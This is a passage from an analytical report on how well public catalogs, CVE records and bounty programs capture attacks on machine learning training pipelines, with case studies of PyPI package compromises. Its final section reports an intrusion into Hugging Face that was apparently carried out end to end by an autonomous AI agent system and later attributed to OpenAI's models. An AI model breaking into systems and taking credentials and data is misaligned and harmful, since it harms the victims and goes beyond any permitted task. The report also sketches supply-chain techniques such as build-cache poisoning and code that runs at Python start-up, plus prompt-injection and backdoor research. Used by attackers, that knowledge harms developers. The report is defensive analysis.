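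The 8 records are a mixed group because a search for "attack" returns attacks by AI, with AI and on AI. One concerns a military drone that may have attacked soldiers in Libya without human control. Another concerns fraudsters who cloned a company director's voice. A third is the theft of $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund that ran on blockchain code and used no machine learning. Two more concern stickers and other tricks that fooled Tesla's Autopilot by manipulating the inputs to a finished system.

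The term "real-world" also fits the 14 papers only loosely, since they are academic research and a few aren't about attacks. One introduced generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images by having two networks compete, and "adversarial" refers to that competition rather than to security. Another proposed a way to make networks more robust. Only one of the 14, a paper on planting backdoors in language models, appears in the study's own mapping as an attack on training.

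Foundjem and colleagues used a more elaborate method for the literature. They started from the same 14 papers, had a language model write a broader search query, and got 4,820 articles. From a random sample of 300, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract attack techniques, vulnerabilities and stages of the machine learning process. The sample yielded 55 distinct techniques, which seem to be the source of the 55 literature "cases". If so, the total of 93 combines 26 case studies and 12 incident records with 55 attack techniques, which are not individual cases.

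The second study's results should also be read with caution. It reports the same counts for the three most common tactics as the first study (30, 21 and 15), although it covered 11 more ATLAS cases and 4 more incident records. The figures were probably carried over. The paper also links attacks to supposed ATLAS techniques that readers can't look up, because it uses identifiers such as "IMP-T1565", whereas real ATLAS technique identifiers begin with "AML.T".

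#### Which stages come out as most affected

Both studies list testing, inference (the use of a finished model), training and data collection as the most affected stages. This ranking doesn't come from counting cases, which makes it less useful as evidence for someone who wants to protect a training pipeline.

Tidjon and Khomh took the 12 tactics then in ATLAS and judged from their descriptions which of seven stages each could affect. Reconnaissance, for example, counts toward all seven because an attacker could gather information relevant to any of them. In their table, testing and inference each have 11 tactics, training has 10, data collection has 7, and monitoring has 3.

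The ranking does not depend on how many cases the researchers collected. It shows that many of MITRE's tactics could apply to training, not that attackers often target it. Foundjem and colleagues used the same table with one more tactic, Credential Access, which they assigned only to data collection. Elsewhere they name pretraining (the first, largest round of training) and inference as the most affected stages, apparently based on the research literature. A count of research papers mostly measures what researchers like to study, and poisoning is a popular topic.

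#### What they found missing from ATLAS

Tidjon and Khomh report 32 scenarios missing from ATLAS, but their own counts of 8 incident records and 14 papers add up to 22. Foundjem and colleagues report 26 missing scenarios, from 12 incident records and the same 14 papers. They also took 26 cases from ATLAS, but those are a different set.

The four records that the later study added from the AI Incident Database all concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides or inserts instructions in a language model's input. The study also highlights some methods as missing from ATLAS, such as stealing a commercial model by querying it many times and extracting training data memorized by a model. For both, an attacker only needs access to the finished model. Extracting memorized data exposes the training set, but the attacker never enters the pipeline.

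Combining the catalogs added no real pipeline attacks to those already in ATLAS. In the second study, the PyTorch theft and the ShadowRay campaign came only from ATLAS. This could mean that ATLAS already has most of the public cases, but searching for "attack" in a database of harms is too weak a test to establish that.

### One attack, several records

Adding up entries across catalogs can count the same attack more than once. Tay, for example, is a case study in ATLAS, incident 6 in the AI Incident Database and AVID-2022-V013 in AVID, so it would count as three attacks on training data instead of one. Because such attacks are rare in all three catalogs, two extra records could noticeably change the total.

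The joined studies avoided this error, perhaps by luck, because both took Tay from ATLAS and searched the AI Incident Database only from 2018 onward. But both counted another case twice. Among the 8 "unique" records in the first study, one has the title of a report by Tencent's Keen Security Lab on Tesla's Autopilot, and another has the headline of a news article about the same research, which described how three small stickers could make a Tesla swerve. The later study kept both records in its list of 12.

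Duplicates like this are easy to miss because their titles have almost no words in common. The researchers seem to have worked from the titles of individual reports, and the AI Incident Database may have several reports for each incident. Counting by incident number would remove many of these duplicates, but not those across catalogs. For those, comparing the victim, date and original sources works better than comparing titles.

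The same software flaw can also appear many times. Foundjem and colleagues also collected CVE identifiers from GitHub discussions and found 834 different CVEs, which appeared 2,183 times across 86 projects. The project with the most was a collection of Python tutorials, which is probably not the weakest point in AI training. Another list, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, has more than 7,000 entries, about a hundred times the number of case studies in ATLAS. It includes a column for CVEs, so many of its entries may be flaws that nobody has exploited.

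Overlap between catalogs can be useful if they gather their records independently. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning gives an estimate of the total number of attacks:

total ≈ (attacks in catalog A × attacks in catalog B) ÷ attacks in both

Suppose catalog A lists 20 pipeline attacks, catalog B lists 15, and 5 are in both. The estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 5, or 60 attacks, of which the two catalogs together list 30. If B's editors copied 3 of the shared cases from A, they found only 12 independently, 2 of which are also in A. The estimate then doubles to 20 × 12 ÷ 2, or 120.

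Real catalogs contain entries copied from each other and draw on the same news reports. A famous case like Tay is likely to appear in all of them, while an obscure intrusion may be missing from every one. Both effects increase the overlap, so an estimate of this kind would probably be too low, and a large overlap would be poor evidence that the catalogs cover nearly all incidents.

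## What do huntr and CVE records show about flaws in ML software?

Thousands of CVE records cover AI software, and many concern packages that training jobs import, but the records are poor evidence about attackers. Most of the flaws in the huntr batch examined below are in software for chatting with, serving or monitoring finished models. Attackers seem to exploit flaws in AI products about as often as flaws in other software, and only a few of the confirmed cases of exploitation involve training tools.

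### From a report to a CVE

Adam Nygate founded huntr in 2020 to pay people for reporting flaws in open-source software of every kind. By 2022 it was the world's fifth-largest issuer of CVEs, according to Protect AI, which sells security products for machine learning. Protect AI bought huntr in August 2023 and limited it to AI projects. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, bought Protect AI in July 2025.

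Huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, as they stood in 2025, set out the procedure:

1. A researcher fills in a form and attaches a proof of concept, which is a working example of the attack. Only the researcher, the maintainers of the software and huntr's staff can see the report.
2. Huntr invites the maintainer to confirm or reject the flaw.
3. If the maintainer doesn't respond, huntr's staff decide, within 45 days.
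4. If the flaw is valid, huntr pays the researcher a bounty and assigns a CVE where one applies.
5. The maintainer or the researcher writes a fix, and huntr pays a bounty for that too.
6. Huntr publishes the report and any CVE 90 days after the researcher submitted it, unless the maintainer asks for more time.

Someone other than the researcher checked each flaw before it got a CVE, although huntr acknowledged that it couldn't rule out false positives. Maintainers could ask huntr not to issue a CVE, and huntr generally agreed unless the flaw put many users at risk. A flaw could therefore lack a CVE because its maintainer objected, while an equally serious flaw got one.

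### What huntr paid for

After the 2023 purchase, huntr's staff asked of each report whether the flaw let an attacker read or write models or training data. If it did, they might multiply the bounty by up to ten. That should have drawn researchers towards training pipelines, but the rules on scope pulled the other way. Huntr typically rejected reports about outdated dependencies, passwords and keys, or live systems. It also marked several other kinds as "informational" unless the maintainer asked for validation:

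- flaws in the automated systems that build and test software
- command injection in a library that an attacker can't reach over a network
- local libraries that load pickle files

Pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, is one of the model file formats that can carry code. Huntr made an exception for servers that let remote users upload such files, but not for training scripts that open checkpoints from the internet.

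These rules are sensible for a bounty program, because the danger of pickle is well known and huntr could have received the same report about every library that reads the format. But people routinely open someone else's checkpoint to fine-tune it, and attackers do hide malware in model files. The PyTorch compromise of 2022 would probably have been out of scope too, because the weakness was in how the installer chose between two package indexes.

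Huntr set up a separate program for model files. Huntr's *New top bounty* offered up to $1,500 for a flaw involving pickle and up to $3,000 for one in any other format. The program covered both files that run code when loaded and backdoors hidden in the model itself, so it is the part of huntr closest to tampering. However, huntr said it could not confirm whether these reports would get CVEs or when it would disclose them.

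A commercial model scanner now uses the findings. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*, many of the threats the scanner detects "typically won't appear" in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's annotated copy of the CVE list. The company does, however, publish a verdict of safe, suspicious or unsafe for each public model on Hugging Face. These verdicts are useful to people about to download a file, but an analyst can't learn from them who made the file or whether it harmed anyone.

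### One batch, sorted by component

Protect AI used to publish huntr's findings in monthly reports. The one from June 2024 is often cited as a list of 32 flaws, the total in SecurityWeek's *Easily Exploitable Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Open Source AI/ML Tools*. The report from Protect AI gives 31, and its table has 31 rows. Sorted by what the software is mainly for, they look like this:

| Use of the software | Products and number of flaws | Total |
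|---|---|---|
| Chat and demonstration interfaces | AnythingLLM 6, LoLLMs 4, ChuanhuChatGPT 1, Gradio 1 | 12 |
| Monitoring language model applications and managing their prompts | Lunary 9 | 9 |
| Serving models and retrieving data for them | Triton Inference Server 3, Qdrant 2 | 5 |
| Compressing models | Intel Neural Compressor 2 | 2 |
| Training models | scikit-learn 1, Deep Java Library 1 | 2 |
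| Collecting data from the web | Scrapy 1 | 1 |

Of the 31 flaws, 26 (84 percent) are in software that people mostly use with a finished model. The other five are in software for the training pipeline, with two in training libraries and three in the web scraper and the compression tool.

All 31 are also conventional software flaws, which NIST's taxonomy leaves out. Twelve are failures of access control, in which the software lets a user do something reserved for someone else. Eleven involve file paths, where an attacker uses a crafted file name to make the program read or write a file it shouldn't. The other eight vary and include the only one with the maximum severity score of 10, a flaw in Neural Compressor that let an attacker insert database commands.

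The scikit-learn flaw is the only one with "training data" in its title. A component that turns text into numbers stored more of the training text than users expected, so anyone who obtained the saved component might be able to read some of that text. The flaw in Deep Java Library could let a malicious archive write files outside the folder where the user unpacked it. On a training machine, those files might include the training code.

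Sorting by product hides some relevant cases. Four of the nine Lunary flaws involve datasets, and one let a user view, change or delete entries in any project's datasets. If a team later fine-tuned a model on examples stored there, an attacker could have poisoned the data without access to the training cluster.

Lunary's nine flaws are all access control failures, each in a different function. A researcher who finds one missing check has good reason to try the neighboring functions, because each flaw may earn another bounty. The count therefore doesn't show that Lunary was less secure than the other products.

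A batch from a different source has almost the opposite profile. Trend Micro's *Introducing ÆSIR* lists 21 flaws that the company found from mid-2025 onwards by having AI search source code and people check the results. At least 12 of them involve deserialization, the step in which a program turns a saved file back into working objects. Ten are in Tencent's AI projects, in functions with names such as "restore_checkpoint" and "load_pretrained". Another flaw is in Megatron-LM, which NVIDIA makes for training large language models. Under huntr's rule on local pickle files, many of the Tencent flaws would probably have been "informational". The searchers' choice of targets and rules seems to explain much of the difference between the two batches. (The 21 flaws also have only 19 CVE numbers, since two of the numbers appear twice.)

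Larger counts aren't much easier to interpret. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* lists 1,624 CVEs (26.7 percent of its total) under machine learning frameworks and 755 (12.4 percent) under data pipelines. Together these make up 39 percent, compared with 16 percent for the training pipeline in the huntr batch, though people also use frameworks to run finished models. The percentages imply a total of about 6,100 AI CVEs, while Trend Micro's ÆSIR article covers 2,986. The two counts may cover different periods, but a slightly broader or narrower definition of "AI CVE" could also explain the gap.

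### How AI projects handle the reports

The most systematic study of huntr's records is *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, a poster from the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Ayala and Garcia (2025) collected 6,427 reports from huntr's website. The reports on AI projects date from after Protect AI bought huntr, and most of the others date from before.

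File path flaws were the most common type in AI projects, at 11.3 percent, followed by access control flaws at 7.6 percent. These were also the two largest groups in the June 2024 batch, but together they made up about three quarters of it, so one month's batch is evidently a poor sample of the whole.

About 72 percent of the AI flaws were rated High or Critical, compared with 25 percent of all NVD entries in 2022. AI software may have worse flaws, but bounty hunters also have an incentive to look for severe flaws and argue for high scores. Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* lists "arguments over CVSS scores" (the standard severity ratings) among the problems of the old program.

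Among AI flaws with an assigned severity, 49.5 percent remained unfixed after disclosure, compared with 0.3 percent for flaws in other software. Ayala and Garcia conclude that flaws in AI software are harder to patch.

Another explanation is that huntr changed what it published. In 2023 it said its first goal under Protect AI was to review reports more consistently and be able to publish them when maintainers were uncooperative or unresponsive. If huntr had mostly kept reports of unfixed flaws private until then, nearly all the older public reports would be of fixed flaws, whatever kind of software they concerned. Maintainers had also had more time to fix the older flaws. The 49.5 percent is still worrying in itself, but comparing it with 0.3 percent probably exaggerates how unusual AI projects are.

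The June 2024 batch shows the same selection effect. Protect AI marked all 31 flaws as fixed and said it had worked with maintainers to release fixes before publication. Someone who read only the monthly reports would think that AI projects fixed every reported flaw.

The average review took 85.7 days, and 81.5 percent of reviews took between one and three months. Ayala and Garcia compare this with the 90 days usually expected of companies. But the dates they collected are when each report was submitted and when it was disclosed. If the review time is the interval between the two, it mainly reflects huntr's rule of publishing after 90 days and is weak evidence of how fast maintainers work.

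Of the AI flaws that had a CVE, 44.4 percent were missing from the NVD. Ayala and Garcia attribute this partly to delays at NIST, which runs the database and fell behind in processing new CVEs in 2024. Many security tools take their data from the NVD, so a company could be running flawed software and get no alert, even though the flaw had a CVE and a public report.

### How many flaws do attackers exploit?

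*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports more than 100,000 new CVEs by mid-November 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025, based on figures from the security firm VulnCheck. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), also using VulnCheck's figures, reports that the share with public evidence of exploitation has stayed at about 1.4 percent. The share that attackers actually exploit is higher by an unknown amount.

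The official American list of exploited flaws is CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It had 1,414 entries in September 2025. Several AI tools joined it in 2026:

| Software | What it does | Addition to CISA's list |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Passes requests from applications to language models | Two flaws, the second on September 2 |
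| Langflow | Builds applications from language models | Early August |
| Ray | Spreads AI work, including training, across many machines | August 17 |
| MLflow | Tracks training runs and stores models | August 19 |

Paganini (2026) covers Langflow's flaw in *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*, and ThaiCERT covers LiteLLM's first in *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities*. Both products work with finished models. CISA added the second LiteLLM flaw in a group of seven, described in eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). The group also included a flaw in JFrog Artifactory, which stores software packages. Artifactory isn't an AI product, but a company may well keep the packages for its training jobs there, so searching CISA's list only for AI tools would miss a possible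 route into a training pipeline.

Ray and MLflow are the two clear cases of training tools with recorded flaws. The Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, let a malicious website or advertisement run code on the machine of a developer who had Ray running (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*). The website tricked the developer's browser into sending commands to Ray, which accepted them because its defense relied on a label that web pages can change in some browsers.

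The MLflow flaw, CVE-2026-64849, let an outsider make an exposed MLflow server send requests to internal addresses, including the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives temporary credentials to the machine that requests them. *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026) cites the security firm watchTowr, which saw attackers use the flaw to steal credentials and scan the internet for exposed servers within hours of the flaw getting its CVE on August 17. CISA added the flaw to the catalog two days later, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) confirms.

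The known harm in the MLflow case is theft. MLflow also stores models, and an intruder with the right cloud credentials might be able to replace them, but there is no report that anyone did.

VulnCheck keeps a broader list of exploited flaws than CISA does. *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (Garrity, 2026) counts 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, compared with 163 in content management systems, the software behind many websites. The content management flaws were a third of all exploited flaws in the period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, so AI products accounted for about 6 percent. The affected AI products included tools for building models and for scaling workloads, gateways, agents and workflow software.

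That 6 percent is not comparable with the 1.4 percent. It is the share of exploited flaws that are in AI products, while the 1.4 percent is the share of all flaws that attackers exploit. For a comparison one needs the number of AI flaws:

exploited share = 28 ÷ (number of AI CVEs in the period)

The share is 1.4 percent if there were 2,000 AI CVEs in those six months. Trend Micro counted a little over 1,000 in all of 2025. If that number doubled in 2026, as the number of all CVEs did, there would be about 1,000 in half a year, and the share would be 2.8 percent. The estimate is rough because some of the 28 are probably older flaws and the two companies may define AI products differently. It suggests that attackers exploit flaws in AI tools at roughly the average rate, or perhaps a somewhat higher one. No comparable figure exists for training tools alone, and it would be very uncertain with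 so few confirmed cases.

An entry on one of these lists also doesn't show how often attackers use a flaw. VulnCheck's *Pwning the AI Stack* reports more than 15,000 successful attacks on the company's decoy systems through three Langflow flaws. All those attacks would add only three to a count of exploited flaws. Because the targets were decoys, the attacks had no real victims, but the company also found hundreds of vulnerable Langflow systems on the internet.

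### The Ray flaw that its developer disputes

Attackers in the ShadowRay campaign used CVE-2023-48022, not the Ray flaw on CISA's list. Researchers at the security firm Bishop Fox discovered CVE-2023-48022 in August 2023. Attackers have exploited it since that September, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*.

Ray accepts jobs over a network and runs their code on a cluster. By default, it didn't require a login to submit a job, so anyone who could reach the interface could run code on the cluster, with access to any data, weights and passwords there.

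Ray's developer, Anyscale, doesn't accept that this is a vulnerability. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* is labeled "Disputed" and gives Anyscale's position that Ray "is not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment". This is a fair description of the design, since the interface is meant to run other people's code and the documentation said to keep it on a private network. But many users put their clusters on the open internet anyway, and attackers targeted them. From version 2.52.0, users can require a token for access.

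The public records on this flaw give very different impressions of the danger:

| Source | Status of CVE-2023-48022 |
|---|---|
| NVD | Disputed |
| Wiz | Severity 9.8 out of 10, exploited since September 2023 |
| CISA's annotation of the CVE record, March 2024 | Proof of concept only |
| Forecasting system EPSS | 92.2 percent chance of exploitation |
| CISA's list of exploited flaws, May 2026 | Not listed |

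The annotation appears in CIRCL's *CVE-2023-48022 (GCVE-0-2023-48022)* (2023), and CISA made it about six months after the first attacks. The last two rows come from Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), which also says there is no vendor fix. That may be why the flaw was missing from CISA's list, which requires a clear remedy as well as evidence of exploitation.

A scanner could miss the flaw if it leaves out disputed CVEs or warns only about flaws on CISA's list. The CVE description names only Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, so a scanner that looks for those exact versions would pass a cluster running another version with the same open interface. A scanner might also fail to find Ray at all. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) points out that Ray is often installed as a Python package inside an AI environment, where an inventory of ordinary business software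 may not include it. Checking whether an outsider can submit a job would be a much better test than checking the version.

The lists disagreed for a time even about the Ray flaw that nobody disputes. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-62593* shows that VulnCheck listed it as exploited by May 2026, three months before CISA did. A company that waited for CISA would have been less protected in the meantime.

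### Bounties, AI-written reports and the count

Bounties affect the number of CVEs because people look for flaws where they can be paid to find them. When Protect AI relaunched huntr in 2023, it offered $50,000 in a contest on Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for using and training language models. Reports about that library would naturally have jumped in the following months, even if its code had not got any worse.

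AI then made reports much easier to write. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, including the data-processing tools Spark and Airflow, had been evaluating huntr reports as a courtesy. In *huntr.com discontinued*, it announced that it would no longer do so because "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". By then language models had helped produce most of the reports the foundation received from any source, but it found those from huntr especially "sloppy". The foundation also complained that huntr had no good way to manage reports automatically. Researchers can still report flaws directly to Apache, but without a bounty.

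The foundation says it told huntr of the decision and got no response. Huntr doesn't seem to have answered in public either. It closed its program for open-source software and gave the burden on maintainers as a major reason, but its announcements don't mention Apache or AI-written reports.

According to huntr, the program stopped taking reports on June 30, 2026, and locked all existing ones on July 31. Reports that staff had not finished processing by then will stay private. Huntr advised users to save their old reports because it couldn't guarantee access after October. Its program for model files was still open when it made the announcement, but it planned to change that program later. Huntr's main business is now contests such as *Inside Job* (2026), which offered $15,000 to people who could get three AI agents to reveal secrets. These attacks use inputs to a finished system, so the contests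 will add little to the record on training pipelines.

Other bounty programs have had similar trouble. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs for widely used open-source software, paused in spring 2026 because people were finding flaws faster than projects could fix them. In October, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) described a freeze at Google's program after a flood of poorly researched AI reports.

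High-quality AI reports are part of the problem too. The maintainer of curl, a tool for transferring data, writes on his blog daniel.haxx.se that AI reports have gone from "slop" to "high quality chaos" since about March 2026. Good reports produce CVEs, whereas bad ones waste a maintainer's time but shouldn't produce a CVE if someone checks them. A VulnCheck researcher quoted by Cornelißen thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of this year's increase in CVEs. Many of the flaws they describe had probably been in the code for years.

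Fixes have not kept up with discoveries. Garrity tracked 1,611 AI-discovered findings with a 90-day disclosure deadline, and by July 21, 2026, maintainers had released patches for only 27. Some deadlines may still have been months away, but at that pace many flaws will become public before they are fixed.

The end of huntr's program will distort the record in the other direction. The CVEs it has already issued remain public, but the reports behind them may not, which would make it hard to repeat Ayala and Garcia's study. New flaws in the same projects will reach the CVE list through other channels if researchers still report them without a bounty. A chart of huntr's CVEs by month would drop to almost nothing in the second half of 2026 because of a business decision by Palo Alto Networks.

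## Which known pipeline compromises do the catalogs miss?

One way to measure a catalog's coverage is to look up attacks reported elsewhere. The list used here has seven publicly confirmed compromises of AI packages and data stores, from December 2024 to November 2026. Five happened before MITRE's July 2026 release of ATLAS, which includes none of them. Only one of the five is clearly a gap, because the other four were less than five months old at the release and MITRE often takes longer than that to add a case.

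Package-advisory databases cover more of the six package compromises than the catalogs do, with records of at least five. These databases list flawed or malicious versions of software packages so that developers' tools can block them.

| Compromise | What the intruder reached | ATLAS, July 2026 | Package-advisory databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ultralytics, December 2024 | A library for training and running image-recognition models | Missing | Recorded |
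| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A library that passes requests to language models | Missing | Recorded |
| PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | A framework for training models | Missing | Recorded |
| mistralai, May 2026 | The Python package for using Mistral's models | Missing | Recorded |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal datasets and credentials | Missing | Not a package |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | The same library as in March | Too late to appear | Recorded |
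| Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026 | A framework for building AI agents | Too late to appear | Not checked |

The comparison doesn't extend to the AI Incident Database or AVID, and it covers the CVE list only for Lightning.

Only ultralytics and Lightning are mainly training software. Developers use the other packages with finished models, so a strict definition of a pipeline attack might exclude attacks on them. But people often install them on machines that also hold training data or the keys to a cluster, and the March attack on LiteLLM reached a company that supplies training data.

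None of the seven is a confirmed case of tampering with a training set or a trained model. The ultralytics attacker mined cryptocurrency, and the rest of the known damage is theft of credentials or data.

### How the ultralytics attack worked

The ultralytics maintainers published their releases through GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. According to ReversingLabs, the attacker got in through a script injection flaw that someone had already reported. Such a flaw lets an outsider insert text into a command that the build system runs.

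PyPI (2024) worked out from public signing logs that the attacker next targeted the cache, where the build system keeps files for reuse between builds. The project's own workflow then built the malicious code into the package and published it. The package on PyPI therefore differed from the source code on GitHub, which looked clean.

Users noticed the Ultralytics compromise before the maintainers did. Gooding (2024) reports in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* that one person spotted the mismatch between GitHub and PyPI, and another complained that version 8.3.41 was using 100 percent of the processor. The package was running XMRig, a cryptocurrency miner.

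The maintainers' first repair failed. Safety's *Critical Supply Chain Attack Targets Ultralytics AI Library* gives the sequence:

- On December 4, 2024, version 8.3.41 appeared with the miner.
- On December 5, the maintainers released 8.3.42 as a fix, but the attacker still had access to the build environment, so the fix contained the miner too. A clean version, 8.3.43, followed later that day.
- On December 7, the attacker published two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, with an access token stolen during the first attack.

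Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours. The number of victims is unknown. ReversingLabs reports almost 60 million downloads, but that figure covers the whole library, not the four malicious versions.

Ultralytics claimed that the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing, a system that records which workflow built a package. *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* (Gooding, 2024) reports that PyPI rejected this claim, and PyPI seems to be right. The signatures on the first two bad releases correctly showed that the project's own workflow had built them, but such signatures can't rule out interference with the build.

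The attack misused compute and could have slowed training on infected machines. But the library contains code that trains models, so someone who could add a miner could probably have added a few lines to change the labels on training images. That would not have caused a processor spike, and users might have taken much longer to notice.

### LiteLLM and a supplier of training data

In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM and published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The maintainers believe the compromise began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that their build system ran, according to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university notice that repeats their summary.

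The second version, LiteLLM 1.82.8, added a file ending in ".pth". Python processes such files every time it starts, so running any Python program in the same environment also ran the malicious code, even if the program didn't import LiteLLM. The torchtriton package in the 2022 PyTorch attack did nothing until a program imported it.

This method also exposed the attack. Integrity360 gives the times for March 24, in UTC:

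| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:52 | The attackers publish version 1.82.8 |
| 11:48 | Researchers at FutureSearch discover the malware after it starts so many copies of itself that their machine crashes |
| 12:44 | The attackers flood the public discussion of the problem with spam and use a maintainer's account to close it |
| 13:38 | PyPI blocks all downloads of LiteLLM |
| 15:27 | The malicious versions are permanently gone from PyPI |

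Version 1.82.8 was available for 2 hours and 46 minutes. Without the attackers' bug, it might have stayed up much longer. The maintainers released a clean version on March 30 from a rebuilt release system, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

One victim was Mercor, a startup that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce data for improving AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, and The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* also reports the company's confirmation. Fortune mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach may have compromised datasets used by Mercor's customers.

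The Mercor case comes closer to training data than any other package compromise, but the evidence that training data was stolen is weak. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) states that the attack exposed "AI training information" and doesn't mention that the reports are unconfirmed. Someone who used the OECD monitor to count thefts of training data would therefore include Mercor as an established case, when "unknown" is the better entry.

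The monitor's second entry for the same attack, the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), dates from August and puts the impact at 434,000 "software pipelines". These are presumably systems for building and releasing software, like the one at ultralytics, and probably few of them train models.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they used compromised GitHub login tokens to push and approve malicious packages. They published to PyPI and also released container images through Docker. The March attack had not affected users of the official Docker image, because that image pinned its dependencies to specific versions. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the malicious code again ran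 when Python started and stole credentials.

The attack on Microsoft's Agent Framework in November followed the same pattern. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* that attackers hijacked the official package and published two versions in about half an hour. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes a program that ran every time Python started and looked for credentials for Microsoft's cloud and GitHub's build system.

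### A worm that reached AI packages

Self-spreading malware infected the Lightning and mistralai packages. It steals a developer's credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of other packages, whose users become the next victims. Security researchers call the campaign Mini Shai-Hulud.

Lightning is the clearest example of a training framework on the list. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that attackers took over the account that publishes it and released two malicious versions on April 30, 2026. Installing either version on a training machine could have let the attackers steal the credentials stored there.

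Mistral (2026) traced its compromise to TanStack, a third-party software package. A worm reached a developer's device, and infected Mistral packages appeared on PyPI and on npm, the main index for JavaScript. Each set was online for roughly three hours on the night of May 11 to 12. The npm packages didn't work because their setup script pointed to a file that didn't exist. Mistral found no impact on its wider infrastructure.

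Cases like this are weak evidence that anyone is targeting AI. The worm spread wherever the stolen credentials allowed and happened to reach an AI company. Whether the attack was targeted may not matter much to someone protecting a training cluster, since the stolen keys work either way, but it matters more for a claim about what attackers want.

### What the advisory databases contain

These databases record compromises quickly. GCVE's *MAL-2026-3201* (2026) shows that Lightning had a malicious-package record by 16:53 UTC on the day of the attack. In OSV, a database of flaws and malware in open-source packages, *MAL-2026-3608* (2026) recorded the mistralai compromise at 05:49 UTC on May 12. Mistral's compromised release was already gone from PyPI by then, so the record could mainly help people who had installed it earlier.

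Other kinds of record took longer. The Python advisory for Lightning, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), appeared 60 days after the attack. In June, GitLab (2026) still listed the solution for Lightning's CVE as "there is no solution available yet", although Sonatype had told users to check that they were on version 2.6.1.

The CVE has the weakness type "Embedded Malicious Code" and, unlike most CVEs, describes something an attacker did. Filtering the CVE list by that weakness type would therefore be a better way to look for package attacks than searching it for AI products.

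The records are less reliable for counting attacks than for blocking packages. Lightning has at least four identifiers across the public databases, plus one in Sonatype's own system. Two of the records list the package under different names, "lightning" and "pytorch-lightning", so an exact search for one name could miss the other record.

LiteLLM has the opposite problem, because counting records would count two attacks as one. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* covers the two March versions, and GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026) puts the March and October attacks, seven months apart, in a single record.

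The GCVE record also contains contradictory findings about the October release. One contributor advises treating any environment with version 1.107.0 as compromised, but Amazon's scanner reported on October 29 that it had found no credential-stealing code. Mandava and colleagues analyzed the malicious code, which is stronger evidence than a scan that found nothing. Amazon may have scanned a different file with the same version number, but the record doesn't explain the discrepancy.

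Two smaller problems would also affect a count. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* lists six affected versions of ultralytics, although only four were malicious, because it includes the two released in between. Including them is a sensible precaution for users, but it inflates the number of malicious releases by half. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026) lists two advisories for mistralai. The second refers to a wave of attacks on May 19, an npm account and charting software, so its text may come from another part of the campaign rather than describe a second compromise of Mistral.

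### The intrusion at Hugging Face

A package database would never include the Hugging Face intrusion, the only attack on the list that began outside a software package. In July 2026, the company found that an intruder had gained access to some of its internal datasets and several credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

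Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

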